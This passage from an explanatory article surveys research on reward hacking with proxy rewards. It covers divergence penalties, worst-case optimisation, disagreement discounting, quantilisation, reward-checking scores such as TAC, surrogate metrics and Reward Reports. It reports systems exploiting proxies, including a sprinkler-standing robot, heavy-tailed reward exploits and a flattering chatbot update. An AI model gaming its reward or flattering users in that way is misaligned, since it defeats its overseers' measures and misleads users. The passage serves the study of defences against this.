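With the heavy tail, the model can incur almost no penalty by giving more extreme answers less often. If the extreme scores come from errors in the proxy, people gain nothing, because nearly all the answers are unchanged. With the light tail, the penalty stays at about 10. Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty can raise true utility to any level if true utility has no upper limit and the error is light-tailed and independent of it.

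They examined two reward models, with about 1 and 7 billion parameters, and found mostly light tails. A search for answers that the larger one overrated found one that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. Giving that answer 1% of the time would add 13 units of KL divergence but raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

Both reward models are small, and the researchers warn that later sources of reward could have heavier tails. They also say that errors in practice are probably not independent of true utility, so the reassuring theorem may not apply. However, the theorem about heavy tails proves only that a harmful policy exists, and training may not find it. A reward with an upper limit rules out such a policy.

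### A different definition of a good proxy

*Correlated Proxies* offers a guarantee based on a different penalty. It calls a reward a correlated proxy if the reward has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the reference policy. This definition is less strict than the one under which a single misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable. In the motorway example, speed is a reasonable proxy when people drive normally because it correlates with short journey times. The correlation breaks down once cars stop on the slip road, which human drivers hardly ever do.

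Let $\Delta$ be the gain in return over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations of the relevant reward under that policy. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, is the ratio of the new policy's frequency of visiting a state-action pair to the reference policy's, averaged over the new policy's visits, minus 1. For example, with a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, a divergence of 1.25 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.41. At a divergence of 4, the bound falls to −0.25, so the new policy could be worse than the reference.

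Chi-squared divergence penalises rare behaviour much more than KL divergence does. In the table above, giving a one-in-a-million answer 1% of the time produces a KL divergence of 0.08 but a chi-squared divergence of about 100. With that heavy tail, the chi-squared divergence also stays near 100 as the answers become more extreme. The bound assumes that the rewards have finite variance, so it would not hold for even heavier tails.

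The new penalty also covers the situations a policy reaches, not just the actions it takes there, because small changes in action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step pushed blood glucose far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives single answers, the new penalty is equivalent to one on actions alone.

The visit frequencies are too complicated to calculate directly, so a second network learns to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the reference policy's, and its output gives an estimate of the ratio. The researchers tested the method on five tasks. Three came from Pan and colleagues, although here the true reward in the diabetes task is health and the proxy is cost. The fourth was a chatbot with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. In the fifth, a robot waters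 tomatoes, but its proxy also rewards standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. The table gives true rewards, and higher is better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Diabetes (thousands) | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
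| Chi-squared penalty on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse, and the new one improved on the reference policy in every task. But the researchers chose the strength of each penalty by checking the true reward, which a designer can't do. The difference between the two penalties' results on the chatbot was also smaller than the variation between training runs.

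### Training against the worst plausible reward

The penalty method still optimises one particular proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward that has correlation $r$ with the proxy under the reference policy, and look for the policy whose return under the worst of them is highest. They call this max-min optimisation. They solve the inner problem exactly, which leaves a single formula to maximise:

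$$r\,\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \Delta_{\text{proxy}}^2}$$

Subtracting $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}^2$ makes the formula less pessimistic, because any policy that raises the proxy must diverge to some extent. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a divergence of 1.25, the worst possible true gain is 0.5, slightly better than the 0.41 that the earlier bound guarantees.

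Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on the same five tasks. All the figures are relative to the reference policy, which scores 0.

| Task | True reward, penalty | True reward, max-min | Worst case, penalty | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Epidemic | −1.04 | 1.25 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Diabetes | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Chatbot | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.84 | −0.10 |
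| Tomatoes | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.51 | −1.37 |

The worst case improved in every task, sometimes by a large amount, but the true reward fell in three of the five. Some of the improvement came from training the second network for longer, which also helped the penalty method. The reference policy scores 0 under every reward considered, so the best max-min policy can't have a worst case below 0. All five trained policies have worst cases below 0, so training didn't find the best max-min policy.

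The worst-case figures also leave out situations that the reference policy never visits. A correlation measured on that policy's behaviour places no limit on how bad those situations could be.

### Discounting rewards when estimates disagree

A reward may also be unreliable where different estimates of it disagree. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, trains five estimators of an action's value and collects scores from three simulated annotators. The agent then chooses the action with the highest

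$$\frac{\mu}{1 + \lambda\,(\alpha\,\sigma_m + \beta\,\sigma_h)}$$

where $\mu$ is the average estimated value, $\sigma_m$ is the disagreement between the estimators and $\sigma_h$ that between the annotators. The constants $\lambda$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each counts. At Singha's settings the denominator is $1 + \sigma_m + \sigma_h$, so an action worth 4 with a total disagreement of 3 scores 1, and loses to an undisputed action worth 2.

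In a small grid world, the goal gave 10 points and a trap gave 4 points that counted only towards the proxy reward. By the end of training, an ordinary agent visited the trap about 16 times per episode, while the new agent almost never did. The new agent made 4 visits with the five estimators but no annotators, and 9 with the annotators alone. Measuring the disagreement without discounting for it barely helped, as the agent still made 13.5 visits.

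This test is easier than it looks because Singha programmed one annotator to give scores that varied five times as much at the traps as elsewhere, so disagreement practically labelled the traps. The new agent's true return was also still negative, at −4.0 compared with −19.8 for the ordinary agent. On a larger grid, the paper lists the new agent's trap visits over the last 100 episodes as 10 in one table and 274 in another, although both tables imply a reduction of about 93%.

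Singha also tested the new method on two simulated walking robots. In one task, its returns stayed near 110, while standard algorithms reached about 350. Singha regards the higher scores as exploitation of the reward, because a separately trained policy with a penalty for jerky movement averaged 108. The result therefore depends on whether that policy is the right standard.

Another problem is that the formula raises the scores of disputed actions when their values are negative, because dividing a negative number brings it closer to zero. An action worth −10 with a total disagreement of 1 scores −5, so the agent prefers it to an undisputed action worth −6. Singha's proof that discounting lowers the score applies only to positive values.

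### Several rewards instead of one

Disagreement between people who wrote their rewards separately would be more informative than simulated noise. If three designers gave the unknown terrain 2, 0 and −5 points, their scores would show that the terrain's value was disputed. The robot could average their rewards, plan for the lowest or ask the designers to resolve the disagreement. Shi and Knox's advice to use several proxies at once has a similar purpose.

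Averaging several rewards helps more when their errors are more independent. Averaging five rewards with independent errors of the same size reduces the typical error by 55%. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the reduction is about 23%, and adding more such rewards can raise it to at most about 29%. Designers who trained at the same company and tested on the same maps probably make many of the same mistakes, and reward models that learn from the same human choices are likely to share errors too.

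In Liu and colleagues' chatbot test, a method that combined several reward models improved only slightly on the reference policy, and its worst-case result was lower than that of max-min training. They also considered training on many sampled rewards, but a small sample might miss important possibilities, a large one would slow training, and rewards with a given correlation are hard to generate in large problems.

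### Quantilisation and side-effect penalties

Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, ranks the actions the reference policy might take by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, instead of looking for the best action. No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the reference policy. With $q = 1\%$, a disastrous action that the reference policy takes once in a million times is taken at most once in 10,000 times.

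The main weakness is that the highest-scoring actions may score well because of errors in the score. Kwa and colleagues analyse almost the same rule, choosing at random among all actions that score above a threshold. If the errors are independent of true utility and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true utility falls back to that of the reference policy as the threshold rises. In that case, lowering $q$ adds risk and eventually brings no benefit.

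Side-effect penalties discourage large changes to the world, including changes nobody anticipated. In one version, which Turner and others published in 2020, the agent estimates how well it could pursue a set of other goals after an action, and compares this with how well it could pursue them after doing nothing. Any difference reduces its reward. An agent that breaks a vase can no longer move it intact, so it loses reward even if nobody mentioned vases.

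However, the penalty also applies to intended changes. For example, a diabetic patient needs a treatment that changes the course of the disease, and doing nothing would be dangerous. The designer therefore has to choose the other goals, the baseline and the strength of the penalty to suit the task. If the penalty is too strong, the agent will do nothing.

### What does caution cost?

All these methods give up some proxy reward, which is a real loss when the proxy is right. Suppose the unknown terrain is worth −5 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. The shortcut then averages $3 - 5p$, which is positive whenever $p$ is below 0.6. A robot that plans for the worst case takes the long way even at $p = 0.01$, giving up an average of 2.95 points per trip to avoid a loss of 2 points on one trip in a hundred. That makes little sense if the terrain only muddies the wheels, but it might if the terrain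 could cause an injury and −5 understates the harm.

The improvement lost by staying close to a reference policy can vary widely between tasks. In the traffic and diabetes tasks in *Correlated Proxies*, training with the chi-squared penalty achieved more than 80% of the improvement over the reference policy that training on the true reward did. In the epidemic task it achieved only about 11%, perhaps because good epidemic policies differ too much from the reference policy for any method that stays close to it. But training without a penalty ended far below the reference policy in all five tasks, so the cautious policy was still better than trusting the proxy completely.

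### Worst cases depend on the candidates

Worst-case planning depends heavily on the most pessimistic candidate value, however unlikely it is. If the candidate values for the terrain omit −5, the worst case for the shortcut becomes 3 points, and the most cautious robot crosses. If they include −50, the robot refuses a shortcut that would save 40 points.

The max-min method also depends on the correlation $r$, since a lower value allows more damaging rewards. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose $r$. They tried several values and used between 0.3 and 0.9, depending on the task.

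They also tested a narrower version of their method, which assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. With only the proxy's features, its worst case was 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the epidemic, both better than the reference policy. With the true reward's features, which include the political cost that the epidemic proxy omits, these fell to −0.12 and −0.17. The guarantee of beating the reference policy had therefore depended on an incomplete list of features.

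### When every estimate agrees and is wrong

Inverse reward design can represent uncertainty about lava only if at least one of the robot's features responds to lava. The 50 raw readings did, even though Alice had forgotten that lava existed. The classifier had only three terrain categories, so it discarded much of that information. Similarly, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that the method couldn't be expected to work if the robot described terrain only by its red, green and blue values, because probably no weighted sum of the three would come close to what Alice wants.

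The robot arm that pressed too hard on a patient is a harder case. If no candidate reward includes force, then averaging, worst-case planning and discounting for disagreement all treat a gentle touch and a dangerous one as equally good. Human annotators who judge from video might also agree with each other.

A reference policy can help here because nobody has to name the attribute missing from the reward. If an older controller always touched patients gently, a penalty on actions it never took discourages pressing hard. This works only if the older controller was gentle and the recorded states and actions distinguish a light touch from a hard one.

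## How can a reward be checked before and after deployment?

Someone who has worked with a robot arm for years can often tell a gentle run from a rough one, even if they can't write a reward for gentleness. Designers can test a reward against such judgements by showing an expert pairs of recorded runs, asking which run is better, and checking whether the reward gives that run the higher return. This can expose mistakes before anyone trains a policy.

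### Does the reward rank runs as an expert does?

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn this comparison into a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, or TAC:

$$\text{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs that the expert and the reward rank the same way, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite ways. $X_0$ is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number that tie only for the expert. The score runs from −1, for opposite rankings, to 1, for identical ones.

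One example compares four prospects for a self-driving car, including a gamble with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash.

| Prospect | Expected return | Reward's rank | Expert's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe trip | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Staying parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

The four prospects form six pairs. The reward's ranking matches the expert's on five pairs and differs on one, the gamble versus staying parked, so the score is $(5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$.

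TAC counts every pair equally, regardless of its importance. In this example, the one wrong pair concerns how much risk the car should take. Under this reward, driving has a higher expected return than parking as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six. Leaving out a preference can lower the score even less than reversing it. A reward that agreed with the expert on five pairs but gave a smooth ride and a jerky one the same return would score $5/\sqrt{6 \times 5} \approx 0.91$. Designers therefore need to look at which pairs the reward gets wrong, as well as the total score.

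Multiplying the reward by a positive number doesn't change the score. Neither does adding potential-based shaping rewards, if the runs in each pair start from the same conditions. Other shaping rewards can lower the score by changing how the runs are ranked.

Muslimani and colleagues also recommend choosing runs that show very different behaviour, for example from agents partly trained on different rewards. In the Hungry Thirsty grid world, scores from 12 runs correlated highly with scores from 1,200. A real robot can fail in many more ways, so it would probably need more runs. The expert also has to be able to see the difference between the runs.

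### Eleven people and a lunar lander

In the 2025 paper, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of ready-made rewards for Hungry Thirsty. They picked the reward that trained the better policy 65% of the time from the formulas alone and 93% of the time with TAC. But the "expert" ranking came from the same task metric that determined which policy was better, so TAC gave the practitioners some information about the correct answer.

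Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. Another group of 11 practitioners tuned eight weights in a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation of landing a spacecraft on a pad. One of the paper's authors served as the expert and judged 148 pairs of video clips, and the participants saw 15 of those pairs. All participants could see the return that their current weights gave each run, but only six also saw the TAC score.

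| | With TAC | Without TAC |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 6 | 5 |
| Landings on the pad | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Standard error | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Average weight changes | 44 | 50 |

Participants with the score also reported a 30% lower workload. The difference in landings is barely statistically significant ($p = 0.042$), and it depends on very few people. With five participants, a mean of 0.20 and a standard error of 0.20 imply that one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. If one more person's reward in that group had worked as well, the group's average would have doubled.

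An agent using the simulator's own reward, which has the same eight features, landed on the pad every time, so good weights existed for participants to find. The study assumes that the features are sufficient, so it can't show whether TAC helps people notice a missing one.

Because people still made 44 changes with the score, the researchers also had software learn the weights. It maximises a smooth version of TAC:

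$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \tanh\big(\alpha\,(G_1 - G_2)\big)\big]$$

where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the returns of the two runs, $y$ is 1 if the expert prefers the first and −1 if the expert prefers the second, and $\alpha$ sets how closely the formula approaches a plain count. Rewards learned this way landed on the pad 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the standard method of learning from preferences, but with ten training runs each the difference could be chance.

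The two methods differed more clearly in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. Cars trained with the new method averaged about 271 seconds for their fastest lap, compared with 278 seconds with the standard method and 276 with the game's default reward. In the standard method, pairs where the learned reward strongly contradicts the expert's ranking have a large effect on the weights. In the new method they have almost no effect, because the tanh curve flattens out. This protects the reward from an expert's mistakes, but it also reduces the influence of judgements that the features can't explain, which may be the best evidence that the reward omits something. Somebody should therefore read those pairs before they are discounted.

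### When the objective has a meter

Some live systems, such as the cooling system of a large building, are much easier to check. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports live experiments by DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane Technologies. Their system saved about 9% of energy at one site and 13% at another.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a controller that was set up to minimize energy use, with comfort and safety as hard constraints. After ruling out some actions, the controller usually picked the one with the lowest predicted energy use, but occasionally tried another that it was uncertain about. The two sites were a university's chiller plant and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

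The proxy was close to the true objective because the owners wanted to use less energy, and a meter measures energy use directly. They also didn't have to decide how much discomfort a kilowatt-hour was worth. But the meter reading alone couldn't prove a saving, because demand for cooling changes with the number of people in the building. So the team ran live A/B tests.

These were two field experiments, not a wide rollout. The survey uses them as its example of reinforcement learning in commercial cooling. It leaves out Google's better-known work on its own data centres for lack of a public primary source showing that the controller used reinforcement learning. The constraints could also miss unmeasured conditions, such as the temperature in a corner of the clinic without a sensor.

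Recommender systems are harder to check because nothing directly measures user satisfaction. Wu, Chang and Heldt (2024) describe a reinforcement-learning system deployed on YouTube that uses predictions of short-term behaviour to choose a list of videos, aiming to maximise long-term satisfaction. They also developed a constraint method to keep the trade-offs between objectives stable. The system was tested in live experiments before deployment, but its operators still had to decide what counted as satisfaction.

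### Measures the system never trains on

An operator can at least record each objective separately, so that a gain on one doesn't hide a loss on another. Meta's chatbot team, for example, tracked both helpfulness and heart reactions, so it could see helpfulness fall as heart reactions rose.

Keeping some measures out of the reward also helps, because a good result on a measure is weaker evidence once that measure is part of the reward. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) calls these oversight metrics and gives differences in performance between demographic groups as an example. It asks designers to explain why each one is not in the reward and why somebody must monitor it.

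A held-back measure also becomes a less reliable check if a team uses it to choose between versions, because the choice favors versions that the measure overrates, much as best-of-$n$ sampling favors outputs that a reward model overrates. If a team tests 20 equally good versions and the measurement errors are independent and normally distributed, the version with the best score will on average appear better than it is by about 1.9 standard deviations of the error. The team therefore needs a fresh measurement, or another measure, for the final check.

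A held-back measure that stays flat provides only weak reassurance. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), the result of a workshop with experts from industry and academia, reports that the effects of ranking changes are seldom large enough to shift measures of satisfaction, well-being or polarisation. Ranking changes can more readily affect how often people report specific experiences, such as harassment, so those reports may be a more useful warning sign.

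### Effects that reverse after months

Some harm doesn't show up in any measure during a two-week test. To detect it, a company can keep a random group of users, called a holdout group, on the old version for months or years and compare them with everyone else. The company can also give a small group a version it suspects is worse.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the experience of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities who attended a workshop. It describes several changes that looked good early and bad later, or the other way round.

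| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality signals from a group's feed | Posts shown up about 0.4% after a month | Less activity after two years |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent | More time spent after a year |
| YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |
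| Bing deliberately made its search results worse | Users worked harder to refine their searches | Users came back less often |

If Bing had rewarded a system for the number of searches, the worse results might have looked like an improvement.

Such reversals seem to be rare. Most participants didn't regard them as a common problem, and suspected that the published literature exaggerates them because they make good stories. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they couldn't find a single experiment in which a significant effect had later become significant in the opposite direction. The exceptions the participants named were changes to content quality, very aggressive attempts to make money from games, and some pricing tests. In at least the first two, a short-term reward can easily leave out something that users care about.

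Effects more often change in size. When Pinterest added notification badges, daily use rose by 7% at first but by only 2.5% in the long run. In an advertising experiment at Pandora, an internet radio service, some effects were more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

The evidence is incomplete because companies usually end tests early when the effects are very large, whether good or bad. Holdouts are also expensive to maintain, and they deny some people a version that is probably better. In many holdouts, engineers add new features to one side over time, which makes it hard to tell which feature caused the difference. A holdout, like a short A/B test, can also miss changes that affect everyone.

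### How Google chose a surrogate for return visits

A system can't easily learn from an outcome that takes months to appear, so engineers look for a surrogate, a quicker signal that predicts that outcome. *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers at Google chose one for a platform with billions of users.

The goal was to get people to return more often. In 20 weeks of logs, only about 2.3% of 2 million users who started out visiting rarely became frequent visitors. Measured over a longer period, this change took 15 weeks on average. A single recommendation has a tiny effect on such a rare and distant event, so using the event directly as a reward would give the system very little to learn from.

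The researchers then went through four steps:

1. They listed behaviour that might predict more visits, such as finishing videos or articles, returning to the same item, exploring varied topics and coming back to the home page.
2. They trained a model to predict, from the first four weeks, which infrequent users would become frequent ones. Given one user of each kind, it ranked the right one higher 69% of the time.
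3. They repeated this for groups of users who had consumed similar amounts, to rule out the explanation that busy users simply do more of everything. Accuracy fell to between 57% and 63%, but two signals remained consistently important: the variety of topics and the time between visits to the home page.
4. They put each signal into the reward of a live recommender and ran A/B tests.

For variety they used entropy, $D = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of a user's recent consumption that falls in topic $i$. An item's original reward $R_0$ became

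$$R = R_0\, e^{5\,(D_{\text{after}} - D_{\text{before}})}$$

The reward is 28% higher for an item that raises the entropy by 0.05 and 22% lower for one that lowers it by 0.05. An item the user ignores still gets no reward, so the system can't increase its reward by showing unfamiliar topics that nobody wants.

In live tests, this reward increased overall enjoyment and a measure of long-term visiting, and the gains grew during the experiment. A second version gave items a large bonus if the user soon returned to the home page and found something else worth their time. It also increased visits, mainly among users who had rarely visited.

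The choice of variety measure mattered. People who became frequent visitors explored more topics, but they also returned to their favourites, so the ratio of distinct topics to items consumed fell. Rewarding that ratio would have pushed users away from the pattern that predicted more visits.

The live tests are stronger evidence than the logs, which can't show that variety causes people to return. But the measure of long-term visiting was still a proxy. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that return visits are only one aspect of a good long-term experience, and the flattering version of GPT-4o also brought users back more often.

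*Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) uses a reward for return visits to items users have saved, and reports better retention in a live experiment with 24 million users.

### Is a complicated surrogate worth it?

The early value of a long-term measure is often the best available surrogate for it. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) examined 1,098 versions from 200 past tests at Netflix. Conclusions based on 14 days of data were about 95% consistent with those based on 63 days.

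That figure makes the surrogate look better than it is at finding improvements. The surrogate identified 65% of the versions that would have been chosen for launch using the 63-day results. *PROXIMA* (2026), which proposes a reliability score for such measures, reports that 79% of the versions the surrogate selected were correct. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 versions should be launched. The surrogate finds 65 of them, misses 35 and wrongly selects about 17. Even with these 52 mistakes, it agrees with the long test about 95% of the time, mostly because it correctly rejects versions that do nothing useful.

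Netflix has also built a surrogate from several measures. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix researchers used 123 past tests to estimate how much the company would have gained by following the old measure or the new one. The estimated gain was larger with the new measure, which Netflix adopted and has since computed for 257 tests.

A surrogate learned from past experiments can appear predictive because of chance. Even if none of the changes tested had any effect, chance would put more active users in one group than the other. That group would have higher engagement after both 7 and 60 days, so the early measure would appear to predict the later one. Sigerson and colleagues recommend splitting each experiment's users in two and calculating the early effect from one half and the later effect from the other. Both halves share any real effect,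 but their random errors are independent.

Logs from ordinary use are even less reliable, because people with more free time use a service more both now and later. In Pandora's 21-month experiment, estimates based on such data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

A surrogate can also fail because people start to optimise it. One workshop participant gave the example of a team that finds a link between engagement at 7 days and at 60 days, then sends everybody a notification every 7 days. Early engagement rises, but the link came from users who returned because they liked the service, and a reminder doesn't make them like it more. The workshop concluded that a company can't validate a surrogate without running at least some long experiments. Even then, a surrogate that works for one kind of change, such as notifications, may be misleading for another, such as a change to the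 ranking.

### A record that changes with the system

Because surrogates go out of date, somebody needs to remember why the company chose them. Gilbert and colleagues propose a document called a Reward Report, which the operator revises throughout a system's life. It has six parts:

- who runs the system, and when its reward is in force
- what the system optimises, which measures stay outside the reward, and how similar systems have failed
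- who is affected, and how they can contest a decision
- how the reward combines and measures its terms
- how the operator tests the system
- when the operator will review the report, and what has changed since the last version

The last part most distinguishes the report from earlier documents such as model cards, which describe a model at one moment. It lists triggers for an early review, such as a measure leaving its safe range or a request from a group with the right to demand an audit. The team with the notifications could write in its report that it chose 7-day engagement because that measure had predicted 60-day engagement in past tests of ranking changes. Anyone who later used the measure to judge notifications would then see that the evidence for it came from ranking changes.

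There is little public evidence that companies use Reward Reports. Gilbert and colleagues wrote one for BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot, with help from its designers, and others for a game-playing program, a film recommender and a traffic simulator. The Reward Reports project page offers a template and invites contributions, but doesn't name any company that has adopted it. Lambert writes in *Deep RL Course documentation* that the most influential systems are hidden inside largely unregulated companies, so the burden of documenting them falls on the public. Outsiders can describe what such a system does, but they usually can't see the weights in its reward.

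*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), the white paper that introduced these reports, expresses hope that they will eventually form part of a certification process, with regulators such as the US Federal Trade Commission among their readers. A regulator could require disclosure of information that volunteers can't obtain. Keeping a report current would be difficult for a product like Cursor's Composer, which could change every five hours, unless software recorded the changes and checked the triggers automatically.

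OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o update cover some of the same questions, including which signals the company added and what its tests missed. But OpenAI published the accounts only after the update had failed.
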